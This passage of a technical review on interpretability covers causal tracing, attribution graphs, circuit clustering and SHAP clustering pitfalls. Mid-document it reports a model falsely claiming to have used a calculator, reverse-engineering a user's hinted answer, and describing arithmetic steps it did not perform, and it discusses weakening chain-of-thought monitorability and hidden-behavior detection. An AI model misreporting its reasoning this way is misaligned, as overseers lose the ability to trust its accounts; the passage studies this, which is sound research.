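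Trusted samples may be harder to obtain than computing time. As few as 50 were enough in one image test, but people must trust the mechanism behind each output as well as the output. When 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger as the test samples, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simplest version and from 1.00 to 0.88 for the version that groups images by class. The method would treat a hidden mechanism as normal if it were common in the trusted set.

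In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. They then use the trusted model as a reference and flag new prompts on which the two models' activations still differ.

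## Do language models reach the same answer in different ways?

Researchers trained the quirky models to have two ways of answering, but ordinary language models may also have several ways of reaching a correct answer. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have memorised the author's birthplace or guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues give this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) and criticise earlier research for treating every correct completion as a recalled fact.

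### Four kinds of completion

Saynova and colleagues sorted completions by asking three questions:

1. Does the prompt call for a fact, and is the prediction of the right type, such as a place? If not, the model is only continuing a text.
2. Is the prediction among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt? If not, it counts as guesswork.
3. Could a surface cue explain the prediction? The cue might be a name typical of one country, or a phrase like "was born in" that makes the model predict "London" for almost anyone.

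They wanted clear examples of each kind rather than a label for every completion. For heuristics, they used invented people, since the model cannot have memorised anything about them. For recall, they kept only stable, correct completions that had no surface cue and whose subjects had many Wikipedia page views, since models are more likely to have memorised facts about popular subjects.

| Kind | Source of the examples | Samples for GPT-2 XL |
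|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct answers about well-known subjects, with no surface cue | 1,322 |
| Heuristics | Stable answers about invented people | 8,352 |
| Guesswork | Answers of the right type that change with the wording | 3,282 |
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences that do not continue with a fact | 1,000 |

Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 correct completions that Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They judged that the model probably relied on heuristics for 510 of them, and that 365 were about subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

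Only the recall group consists entirely of correct answers, because guesses can be wrong and invented people have no birthplace. The experiment therefore compares ways of completing a sentence rather than ways of reaching the same answer.

### Causal tracing

To see whether the model processed the four kinds differently, Saynova and colleagues used *causal tracing*, which Meng and colleagues had introduced in the 2022 study. It measures how much each internal state contributes to a prediction. A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and has an internal state for each token at each layer. The method has three steps:

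1. Run the prompt normally and record the internal states and the probability of the answer.
2. Run it again with the subject's representation corrupted, which lowers that probability.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but restore one internal state to its original value and see how much of the probability returns.

Saynova and colleagues express the result as a share of the lost probability:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{normal}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

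If the probability of "Sweden" falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and restoring one state raises it to 0.35, that state's effect is 50%, because restoring it recovers half of the lost probability. Restoring the state at each token and layer in turn produces a map of where the model processed the subject.

Meng and colleagues' average map peaked at the last token of the subject, in the MLP blocks of the middle layers. Unlike attention heads, these blocks process each token separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP blocks recall facts about the subject.

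Saynova and colleagues found this peak clearly in only one of their four groups, exact recall. For guesswork and generic text, the decisive states were in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, and for heuristics no position stood out.

They then mixed 330 recalled facts, 340 heuristic completions and 330 guesses. The average map again peaked in the middle layers, although 67% of the samples came from groups that did not show this pattern on their own.

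One kind of prediction can dominate an average taken over several kinds. Suppose restoring a certain state recovers 30% of the lost probability for recalled facts and none for the other two kinds of prediction. In an even mixture of the three, its average effect is 10%. If every other state has an average effect of 5%, this state will appear to be where the model retrieves its answers, even though restoring it has no effect on two-thirds of them. Saynova and colleagues suggest that recalled facts may dominate because the model predicts them with more confidence.

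A second test gave a similar result. Blocking information from the subject to the last token reduced the probability of the prediction by about 80% for recalled facts, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. An earlier study of mixed completions had reported 60%, halfway between recalled facts and guesses. Blocking had almost no effect on heuristics, but this group is itself a mixture, because some of its completions depend on the person's name and others would be the same for any name.

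A small neural network could also distinguish the four kinds by their causal tracing results, with 72% to 78% accuracy depending on the language model, compared with 25% for guessing. But the prompts differ too. One group has invented names and another has sentences from Wikipedia, so the network may have detected some of these differences instead of different mechanisms. Saynova and colleagues also found that the results within a group changed with the probability of the predictions, so the groups may not be uniform.

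### Attribution graphs

Causal tracing shows where a computation happens but not what it consists of. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the steps that lead to one output for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, build these graphs.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a *replacement model*, which imitates the MLP blocks using millions of units, most of which are inactive at any time. Many of these units, called *internal features*, respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or numbers ending in 5.

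In a small test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original for only 50% of prompts. The researchers therefore add correction terms for each prompt they study, so that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed.

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active internal features, the correction terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from feature *s* to feature *t* is

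$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of *s* and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* is the weight of the connection. The incoming links of a feature add up to its total input. If "Dallas" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards "Texas", it contributes 1.2 to the input of "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues then remove the weakest nodes and links, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and still explains about 80% of the behaviour.

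Two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, so a graph is only a hypothesis about how the original model works. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested such hypotheses by changing the original model's internal activity. The graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

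### Computing, guessing and working backwards

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, solved math problems in writing. One problem required the square root of 0.64. According to the graph, the model actually computed the square root of 64 and got the correct answer, 0.8.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model had apparently guessed, but Lindsey and colleagues cannot rule out that their method missed one.

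They then gave the model the cosine problem with a hint, in which the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the graph showed that the model divided 4 by 5 to find the cosine that would lead to the user's answer. It wrote 0.8, the same number as in the square root problem, but reached it by working backwards.

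Two experiments support this account. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggested answer, the model's written steps in the cosine problem led to the new number, but the model still found the right root in the square root problem.

These examples show that different mechanisms can produce the same number, but not how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues chose problems where they already suspected the result, and their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't show why the model used the hint, because the method doesn't explain how the attention patterns form.

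### Two computations on one input

A model can also use several mechanisms for one prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one computation estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

The estimate and the table both contribute to the same answer, so they are not two explanation pathways. The model needs the table to determine the last digit and the estimate to determine the tens. It would have two pathways if it used the estimate and the table for some sums but had memorised the answers to others.

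The model also runs parallel computations on the Dallas prompt, but here each one supports the whole answer. The graph contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues report that parallel mechanisms are the norm in their graphs. Two prompts with the same answer may therefore share all their mechanisms and differ only in how much each mechanism contributes.

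*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a case with three mechanisms. Given "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and a question about box D, a model can find the key in these ways:

- by position, because box D belongs to the first pair
- by the words themselves, because the key is in the same pair as "box D"
- by a pointer that leads directly to the word "key"

### Combining causal models

If a network uses different computations for different inputs, a single algorithm will describe it only partly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, therefore combine several algorithms and assign each to the inputs on which it describes the network well. They write each algorithm as a *causal model*, a set of variables with rules for calculating some from others.

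They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. One hypothesis is that a layer contains the sum of the first two numbers, which the network later adds to the third:

$$P=X+Y,\qquad \text{output}=P+Z$$

To test a hypothesis like this, Pîslar and colleagues copy part of the network's activity from one calculation into another. Suppose the network is adding 1 + 2 + 3, and they insert the activity from 4 + 5 + 6 that should represent *P*, which is 4 + 5 = 9. If the hypothesis is right, the network will add 9 and 3 and output 12. If that activity represents only the first number, the output will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The hypothesis's accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the predicted output.

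Up to layer 4, the network represented the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it had added them all. Between those layers, no hypothesis about a partial sum was fully accurate, though *X* + *Y* did better than the other pairs. Pîslar and colleagues attribute this advantage to GPT-2 processing the numbers in order, so that at *Y* it has access to *X* but not *Z*.

They give an example of a combined model that divides the inputs by the size of *X*:

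| Inputs | What the network adds first |
|---|---|
| *X* up to 3 | *X* + *Y* |
| *X* from 4 to 6 | *Y* + *Z* |
| *X* above 6 | All three numbers at once |

The last row is the *trivial model*. It is always accurate, because the network outputs the sum, but it doesn't describe any intermediate step. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure a combined model's coverage as the share of inputs it assigns to the other algorithms. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy and zero coverage, while using *X* + *Y* for every input gives full coverage but lower accuracy.

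To find a good division of the inputs among the algorithms, the researchers choose a minimum accuracy and test the swaps between all pairs of inputs. For each algorithm, they collect as many inputs as possible while keeping accuracy at or above the minimum. They assign the largest of these sets to its algorithm, then repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

Combining algorithms helped most when the required accuracy was high. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (*X* and not *Y*)", with 64 possible inputs. When 100% accuracy was required, each algorithm alone covered at most 50% of the inputs in one comparison, while their combination covered 75%. In another comparison, each alone covered less than 50%, while a combination covered 88%. When only 80% accuracy was required, each algorithm alone covered all the inputs, so combining them did not help.

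Some of this gain comes from the search method itself, because it assigns inputs to an algorithm only after testing which inputs that algorithm works on. The different algorithms in a combined model also may not be different ways of solving the problem. At layer 7, for instance, the network may have added *X* and *Y* for one input but not yet for another. It could be doing the same calculation on both inputs and reaching this step at different layers.

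### Clustering prompts by circuit

Pîslar and colleagues had to propose the possible algorithms first. Another approach is to find the circuit for each prompt and group prompts with similar circuits, without deciding in advance what the circuits compute.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested this with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They used 15 wordings and put the recipient's name either before or after the giver's. For each prompt that the model completed correctly, they traced which components caused its attention heads to attend to particular words and which signals those components sent. They then clustered the resulting circuits by Jaccard distance.

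In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each order of names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits for the same task formed many small clusters, grouped by wording.

The same attention head in GPT-2 picked out the recipient in both clusters, but it used different signals. When the recipient came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four other heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the recipient came first, this cue was useless, and the head relied on more general signals about sentence structure. A method that recorded only which heads were active would have missed this difference. Franco and colleagues' descriptions of the signals are tentative because another language model wrote and checked them. Their method also does not trace what happens inside the MLP blocks.

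In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao show why the usual practice of finding one circuit per task can be misleading. Researchers typically score every internal connection for each prompt, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring connections. They then check the circuit's *faithfulness*:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

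Here *m* measures how strongly the model's output favors the correct answer. *C* is the circuit alone, *G* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every connection disrupted. A circuit that works as well as the full model has a faithfulness of 1.

Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box and looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
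|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An even mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture worked for both tasks, so its high faithfulness did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms. It shared 15% of its connections only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the box circuit and 28% with both.

They then looked for different mechanisms within single tasks by varying the wording, difficulty or subject matter. In 136 comparisons across three models, they tested whether the circuit for one variant also worked for another:

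- It worked in both directions in 43 comparisons.
- It worked in only one direction in 86.
- It worked in neither direction in 7.

One-way results are hard to interpret because one mechanism might include the other or only overlap with it. The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence that the mechanisms differ.

Finally, Rai and colleagues clustered the connection scores of individual prompts to see whether the variants separated without labels. In all seven comparisons, most prompts fell into clusters made up mostly of one variant. The share was 100% for the sentences about giving and 87% to 99% for the boxes, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven cases, the clusters' circuits clearly worked for different variants. When the researchers split the prompts at random instead, they still saw a boundary in two cases.

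For the other 129 comparisons, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. The researchers also set the number of variants themselves, because the clustering algorithm's estimate produced too many groups. Clustering by circuit can therefore detect large differences in mechanism, but it can't yet reliably count the mechanisms.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent within a task, but disabling another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as disabling the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task but much less consistent within it. Clustering prompts by whole components may therefore miss real differences, while clustering them by neurons may separate prompts that the model handles in the same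 way.

Some components also do the same job for very different prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that describe it. When the task was to name a country's capital, one attention head in Llama 3.1 8B produced words related to cities for both kinds of prompt. When the task was to name a product's maker, it produced words related to companies.

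Clear clusters may also be rarer outside carefully designed tasks. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 57 mistakes on tests of instruction-following, coding and mathematics, 23 of them with detailed attribution graphs. No single structural measure separated the graphs cleanly into groups. The sample was small and included only wrong answers, so the mechanisms behind correct answers may still be separable.

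*ADAG* (2026) uses clustering to group internal features in attribution graphs, not to group prompts. This automates the work of combining related features into steps such as "Texas", which makes a graph easier to read but does not show which prompts share a mechanism.

### Can written reasoning replace these methods?

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reading this text is much easier than tracing circuits. If it accurately described the model's computation, researchers could compare chains of thought to find different ways of reaching the same answer.

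Some written explanations come too late to have affected the answer. After Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got the answer. It described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph showed that it had instead used the estimate and the memorised table.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, because that text becomes part of the model's input. But the model might give the same answer without the text, and the text may leave out what decided the answer. In a common test, researchers put a hint in the prompt and, when the model follows it, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), models trained to reason in writing still omitted hidden hints in roughly 40% of test cases. One proposed cause is that a model performs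 many computations in parallel, while text must present steps one at a time.

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model cannot solve the problem without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this, and a third in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which the text influenced the answer more on harder problems and in models trained for reasoning. Larger models without that training often reached their answers without relying on the text.

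Language models now need written steps for fewer problems. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

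In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend at OpenAI. Models that predict text better before any further training can solve more problems without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder.

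Several methods compare a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests whether a model relies on the same internal concepts when it answers directly and when it reasons in writing first. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks both the written reasoning and the internal states as the model reasons. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the two changed in more similar ways when the reasoning was faithful.

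Attribution graphs can also help. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier to predict from a graph's structure whether a written reasoning step is correct. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), which studies models that answer from retrieved documents, reports that correct answers tend to have deeper and more connected graphs than unfaithful ones. Both papers' classifiers are trained to distinguish good outputs from bad ones, so they don't separate two ways of reaching the same correct answer.

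Written reasoning can still suggest how a model may have reached its answer. If the model writes out a calculation in one case and cites a user's answer in another, a researcher can change the user's answer and see which result changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did. This test requires no access to the model's internals. But similar written reasoning is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since the model may have used the user's answer in only one case and mentioned it in neither.

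## When do the detected groups mislead?

A method that groups samples by their explanations can separate samples that the model handles by the same rule, or merge samples that the model handles by different rules. Both errors can happen even when every attribution is exactly right.

### Two groups under one rule

Suppose a dementia model adds a memory score to a scan score, and both scores average zero. One patient has a memory score of 3 and a scan score of 0, and another has the reverse, so both get a total of 3. In a linear model, each SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the mean. Both weights here are 1 and both means are 0, so each patient's SHAP values equal their scores. The resulting vectors, (3, 0) and (0, 3), are 4.24 apart, so a clustering algorithm could easily put the patients in different groups, even though the model did the same addition for both.

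For any linear model with weights *w<sub>j</sub>*, the distance between the SHAP vectors of two samples *x* and *y* is

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j-y_j)^2}$$

Clustering the SHAP values is therefore equivalent to clustering the raw data after multiplying each feature by its weight. If one clinic refers patients with memory problems and another refers patients with abnormal scans, the two clusters come from the referrals. They are still pathways in the sense of input features, because the model relies on different evidence for the two kinds of patient, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model has a separate rule for each.

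Clusters can also appear when the data have no gaps. For example, a model might use two features, each spread evenly around zero, and add 1 point for each positive feature and subtract 1 for each negative one. Each feature's SHAP value is then either +1 or −1, so the samples fall into four clusters. Two of these, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have the same prediction, 0.

Lin and Fukuyama's simulation produced the same arrangement, with two clusters for class 3. Their formulas include an interaction, the product of *x*₁ and *x*₂, but the four clusters alone would not have shown this. A model that only adds points could sort samples by sign into the same three classes, with totals of 2 for class 1, −2 for class 2 and 0 for class 3.

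### Clusters from decision trees

A decision tree puts a sample through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end point, or *leaf*, which determines the prediction. The sample's SHAP values therefore change only when a feature crosses a threshold in one of these questions.

Suppose the risk of a disease rises steadily with age, and a decision tree approximates this with thresholds at 50, 60 and 70. Patients aged 61 and 69 then have the same attribution, but a patient aged 71 has a different one. If the tree classes everyone over 60 as high risk, that class contains two sharply separated clusters, even though the risk doesn't jump at 70.

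In pictures of handwritten digits and in their Alzheimer's data, as in their simulation, Lin and Fukuyama found clusters that matched a decision tree's leaves. XGBoost combines many trees, which makes the steps smaller but doesn't remove them. In the Alzheimer's data, the SHAP values from XGBoost formed several groups within each diagnosis. Those from a neural network showed a continuous progression from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease, and only the healthy patients were clearly separate. Patients from the same XGBoost group stayed near one another on the network's map, but without gaps between the groups.

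The two models were about equally accurate (93% for XGBoost and 91% for the network), although the network was tested on fewer records because it could not use incomplete ones. Lin and Fukuyama consider XGBoost a great candidate for finding subgroups, partly because its SHAP values form large, cohesive clusters. But a model that tends to produce clusters will also produce them from a gradual progression, so the network's result is a reason to doubt that the XGBoost groups are separate forms of the disease.

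### Clusters from maps

Mapping the attributions with UMAP can add further boundaries. UMAP can split a cluster into a finer grouping than the data contain, according to *Using UMAP for Clustering* in the umap-learn documentation. It can also hide a group. Coenen and Pearce found that UMAP could not separate a small, dense cluster from a wide, sparse one surrounding it, especially in data with many dimensions. Examples that follow a rare pathway inside a varied class could form such a small, dense cluster.

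For t-SNE, the other common mapping method, there is a mathematical proof that the map cannot show how well separated the clusters are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace this to the way t-SNE measures similarity. For a sample *i*, the similarity of sample *j* is

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

where *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the distance between the two samples and *σ<sub>i</sub>* sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top of the fraction and every term at the bottom by the same factor, which cancels out. The similarities stay the same, and so does the map.

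Suppose the squared distances are 1 within two groups and 9 between them. The distances are then 1 and 3, and the silhouette score is 0.67. After adding 1,000 to every squared distance, the distances are 31.64 and 31.76, and the silhouette score is about 0.004. t-SNE can draw exactly the same map for both datasets, even though the groups have almost disappeared in the second.

Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its map looked almost the same as the original dataset's map. They also showed that adding a single point at the centre of some high-dimensional data can make two clear clusters disappear from the map, and that t-SNE often places distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. An analyst should therefore measure the separation between groups in the original attributions rather than on a map.

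### Exclusive-or: one pathway or two?

Merging is harder to notice than false separation because it leaves no separate cluster to inspect. The simplest case is *exclusive-or*, a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, the average output is 0.5.

For the input (1,0), revealing the first feature leaves the expected output at 0.5, because the output still depends on the second feature, which is as likely to be present as absent. Revealing the second feature then raises the expected output to 1. The same happens in the other order, so whichever feature is revealed first gets 0 and the other gets 0.5, and each feature's average is 0.25. The calculation for (0,1) gives the same result, so the two inputs have identical SHAP values and no clustering algorithm can separate them.

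Changing the comparison group does separate them, but in contradictory ways:

| Comparison group | SHAP values for (1,0) | SHAP values for (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| All four inputs | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Only (0,0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Only (1,1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The explanation for the output on (1,0) depends on the comparison input. It is the presence of the first feature if that input is (0,0), and the absence of the second if it is (1,1).

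There may not be two pathways to find. We can state the rule as "the features differ", which gives one reason for both inputs, or as "the first feature is present without the second, or the second without the first", which gives two. Both statements describe the same function, so we can't use attributions computed from the outputs to choose between them.

The inside of a network might. One network could compute the rule as

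$$\max(0,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,x_2-x_1)$$

with one neuron for each term. The input (1,0) activates only the first neuron and (0,1) only the second, so the network has a separate mechanism for each. Another network could compute

$$\max(0,x_1+x_2)-2\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$$

In the second network, each input adds up to 1 at the start and everything after that is identical, so the network has one mechanism. If the question is about mechanisms, merging the two inputs is an error for the first network but not for the second.

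The output also responds differently to the same change. Adding the first feature raises the output when the second is absent and lowers it when the second is present. Methods that split the data by feature effects, such as GADGET, could use this difference to separate the inputs.

### Strokes that move between pixels

Lin and Fukuyama trained three models on 20,000 pictures of handwritten digits and examined the SHAP values for another 5,000. The most accurate model had the least separated clusters.

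| Model | Accuracy | Clusters in the SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 80% | Many small ones, matching the leaves |
| XGBoost | 96% | One for each digit |
| Convolutional network | 98% | Separate ones for 5, 7, 8 and 9, with the other digits merged |

Lin and Fukuyama's explanation is that the network recognises a stroke wherever it appears, but a SHAP value belongs to a fixed pixel.

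Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever any pixel in a four-pixel picture is bright. Compared with a blank picture, a bright first pixel gives the attributions (1, 0, 0, 0) and a bright second pixel gives (0, 1, 0, 0). These attributions are 1.41 apart, although the network detected a bright pixel both times. In real pictures, this kind of variation can be larger than the difference between two reasons.

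Sampling noise may have contributed. Lin and Fukuyama note that SHAP values for neural networks usually have to be estimated by sampling, whereas trees have a dedicated algorithm. The experiment also compared different digits rather than different reasons for predicting the same digit. But if the clusters of several digits merge, two ways of recognising a 2 would probably be even harder to separate. Concept Relevance Propagation avoids the position problem.

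### A test on nine datasets

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) provides the best evidence of how often grouping fails. Delzer and Bender wanted to compare methods for correcting image classifiers that rely on a confounder. Most of these methods need to know which pictures contain the confounder, so they tested whether SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, could supply the labels.

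They used five sets of pictures, each with two classes:

- *Squares*: artificial pictures of a small square. The class depends on the brightness of the square, and the confounder is the brightness of the background.
- *Smiling*: photographs of celebrities who are smiling or not. The confounder is the opacity of a watermark in the corner.
- *Blond*: photographs of celebrities with or without blond hair. The confounder is gender.
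- *Camelyon17*: microscope pictures of tissue with or without breast cancer. The confounder is a difference in colour between two hospitals.
- *Follicles*: microscope pictures of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The confounder is the follicle's size.

They made two versions of each of the first four sets, with 1,000 pictures per version. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the confounder and 98% of the other class had the opposite value. This left each class with a minority group of ten pictures, or 1% of the total, in which the confounder had the value typical of the other class. In the asymmetric version, only one class had such a group. They used Follicles unchanged, with a smallest group of about 8%, for nine versions in all.

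The failure was almost invisible in ordinary accuracy. On symmetric Squares, the network classified 97.5% of the 200 validation pictures correctly. Only four of these pictures came from the minority groups, and the network got all four wrong. On a test set with groups of equal size, its accuracy was 51.1% overall and 1.8% in the worst group.

Delzer and Bender then applied SpRAy to the training and validation pictures. The table shows how many of the pictures SpRAy assigned to a minority group belonged there.

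| Version | Correct minority labels |
|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20% and 58% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | No usable labels |
| Blond, symmetric | No usable labels |
| Blond, asymmetric | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 73% in one class, no usable labels in the other |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 82% |
| Follicles (two smallest groups) | 76% and 63% |

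Four of the nine versions lacked a complete set of usable labels. The paper lists the symmetric version of Smiling among these four in one passage, but its results tables include that version and omit the asymmetric one.

The 20% for Smiling means that only six of the 30 pictures SpRAy assigned to a minority group belonged there. The group had ten members, so SpRAy found more than half of them but mixed them with 24 other pictures. Someone inspecting that cluster would have had trouble seeing what its members had in common.

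Delzer and Bender blame both small groups and complex confounders. Complexity seems to matter more than size, because SpRAy found the groups of ten in Squares almost perfectly. In one class of asymmetric Camelyon17, both groups had 250 pictures, yet only 71% and 65% of the labels were right. The watermark in Smiling was also harder to detect than the copyright tag in the horse pictures. The watermark appeared in every picture and varied only in opacity, while the tag was either present or absent.

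Memorisation may also have made the task harder. In seven of the nine versions, the network classified every training picture correctly, including those in the minority groups, but misclassified many new pictures of the same kind. If it recognised each minority picture by its own accidental details, the heatmaps for those pictures would have had little in common.

Delzer and Bender got these results only by outlining the clusters by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. They tried many settings and already knew which confounder they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results. UMAP also often split the majority group into several pieces, which could mislead an analyst who doesn't know how many groups to expect.

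Some clusters reflected features that nobody had planned. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped together images partly covered by a black bar. In Blond, it often grouped images by background colour. These features may have been real confounders, since the black bar appeared in only one class, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to test this. A cluster may therefore reflect a real confounder even if it doesn't match the expected group.

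Poor labels can also weaken a correction. On symmetric Smiling, one method that retrains the network to be less sensitive to the confounder raised the average accuracy across the four groups from 51.3% to 68.7% with true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels. On symmetric Squares, however, the same method did better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such fluctuations mostly to the validation sets, which had only two pictures per minority group for choosing the best settings.

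### Correlated features

When two features carry much the same information, the division of credit between them can be arbitrary. Suppose a model outputs *x*₁, and *x*₂ is an exact copy that the model never uses. Both features average 0, and both equal 1 for the sample being explained. An interventional calculation credits only the feature the model uses, so it gives the attributions (1, 0). A conditional calculation credits features for the information they carry, so it gives (0.5, 0.5), because knowing either feature reveals the other.

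This affects the two groups of Alzheimer's patients that Lin and Fukuyama found with XGBoost. The groups differed mainly in the credit for two tests, CDRSB (a dementia rating based on interviews with the patient and a carer) and MMSE (a short examination of mental abilities).

| Group | Average SHAP value of CDRSB | Average SHAP value of MMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

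Lin and Fukuyama hypothesize that treatments aimed at the abilities each test measures might work better in the matching group. But both tests assess memory, among other things, so their scores are probably correlated. The groups could reflect which of two similar measurements the trees happened to split on, rather than two kinds of patient.

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, studied how often this kind of inference goes wrong. They reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data. They then simulated data with known relationships and checked whether the explanations gave the correct direction of the features' effects and ranked their importance correctly. The explanations often looked reasonable on average but varied widely, and some were badly wrong even when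 the model was accurate. Of the data's properties, correlation between features contributed most to the errors.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features are nearly interchangeable, one good model may rely more on the first and another on the second. A stable ranking, which stays the same for both models, is then unfaithful to at least one of them. The remaining option is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

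The paper's proposed remedy, DASH, combines the attributions of an ensemble of models. This helps identify which features are useful in general, but it doesn't suit the search for pathways in one particular model, where faithfulness to that model matters more than stability.

### What an attribution cannot tell us

Even when a cluster of patients has a high attribution for memory, a slightly different memory score might not change their predictions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that inferring such effects from attributions can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is another name for the summation property of SHAP values. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single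 features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

For example, suppose a model has one feature, every sample in the comparison group has the value 0, and we want to explain a sample with the value 5. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the output at 5 minus the output at 0.

| Output at 0 | Output at 5 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
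| 0 | 2 | 2 | The output rises |
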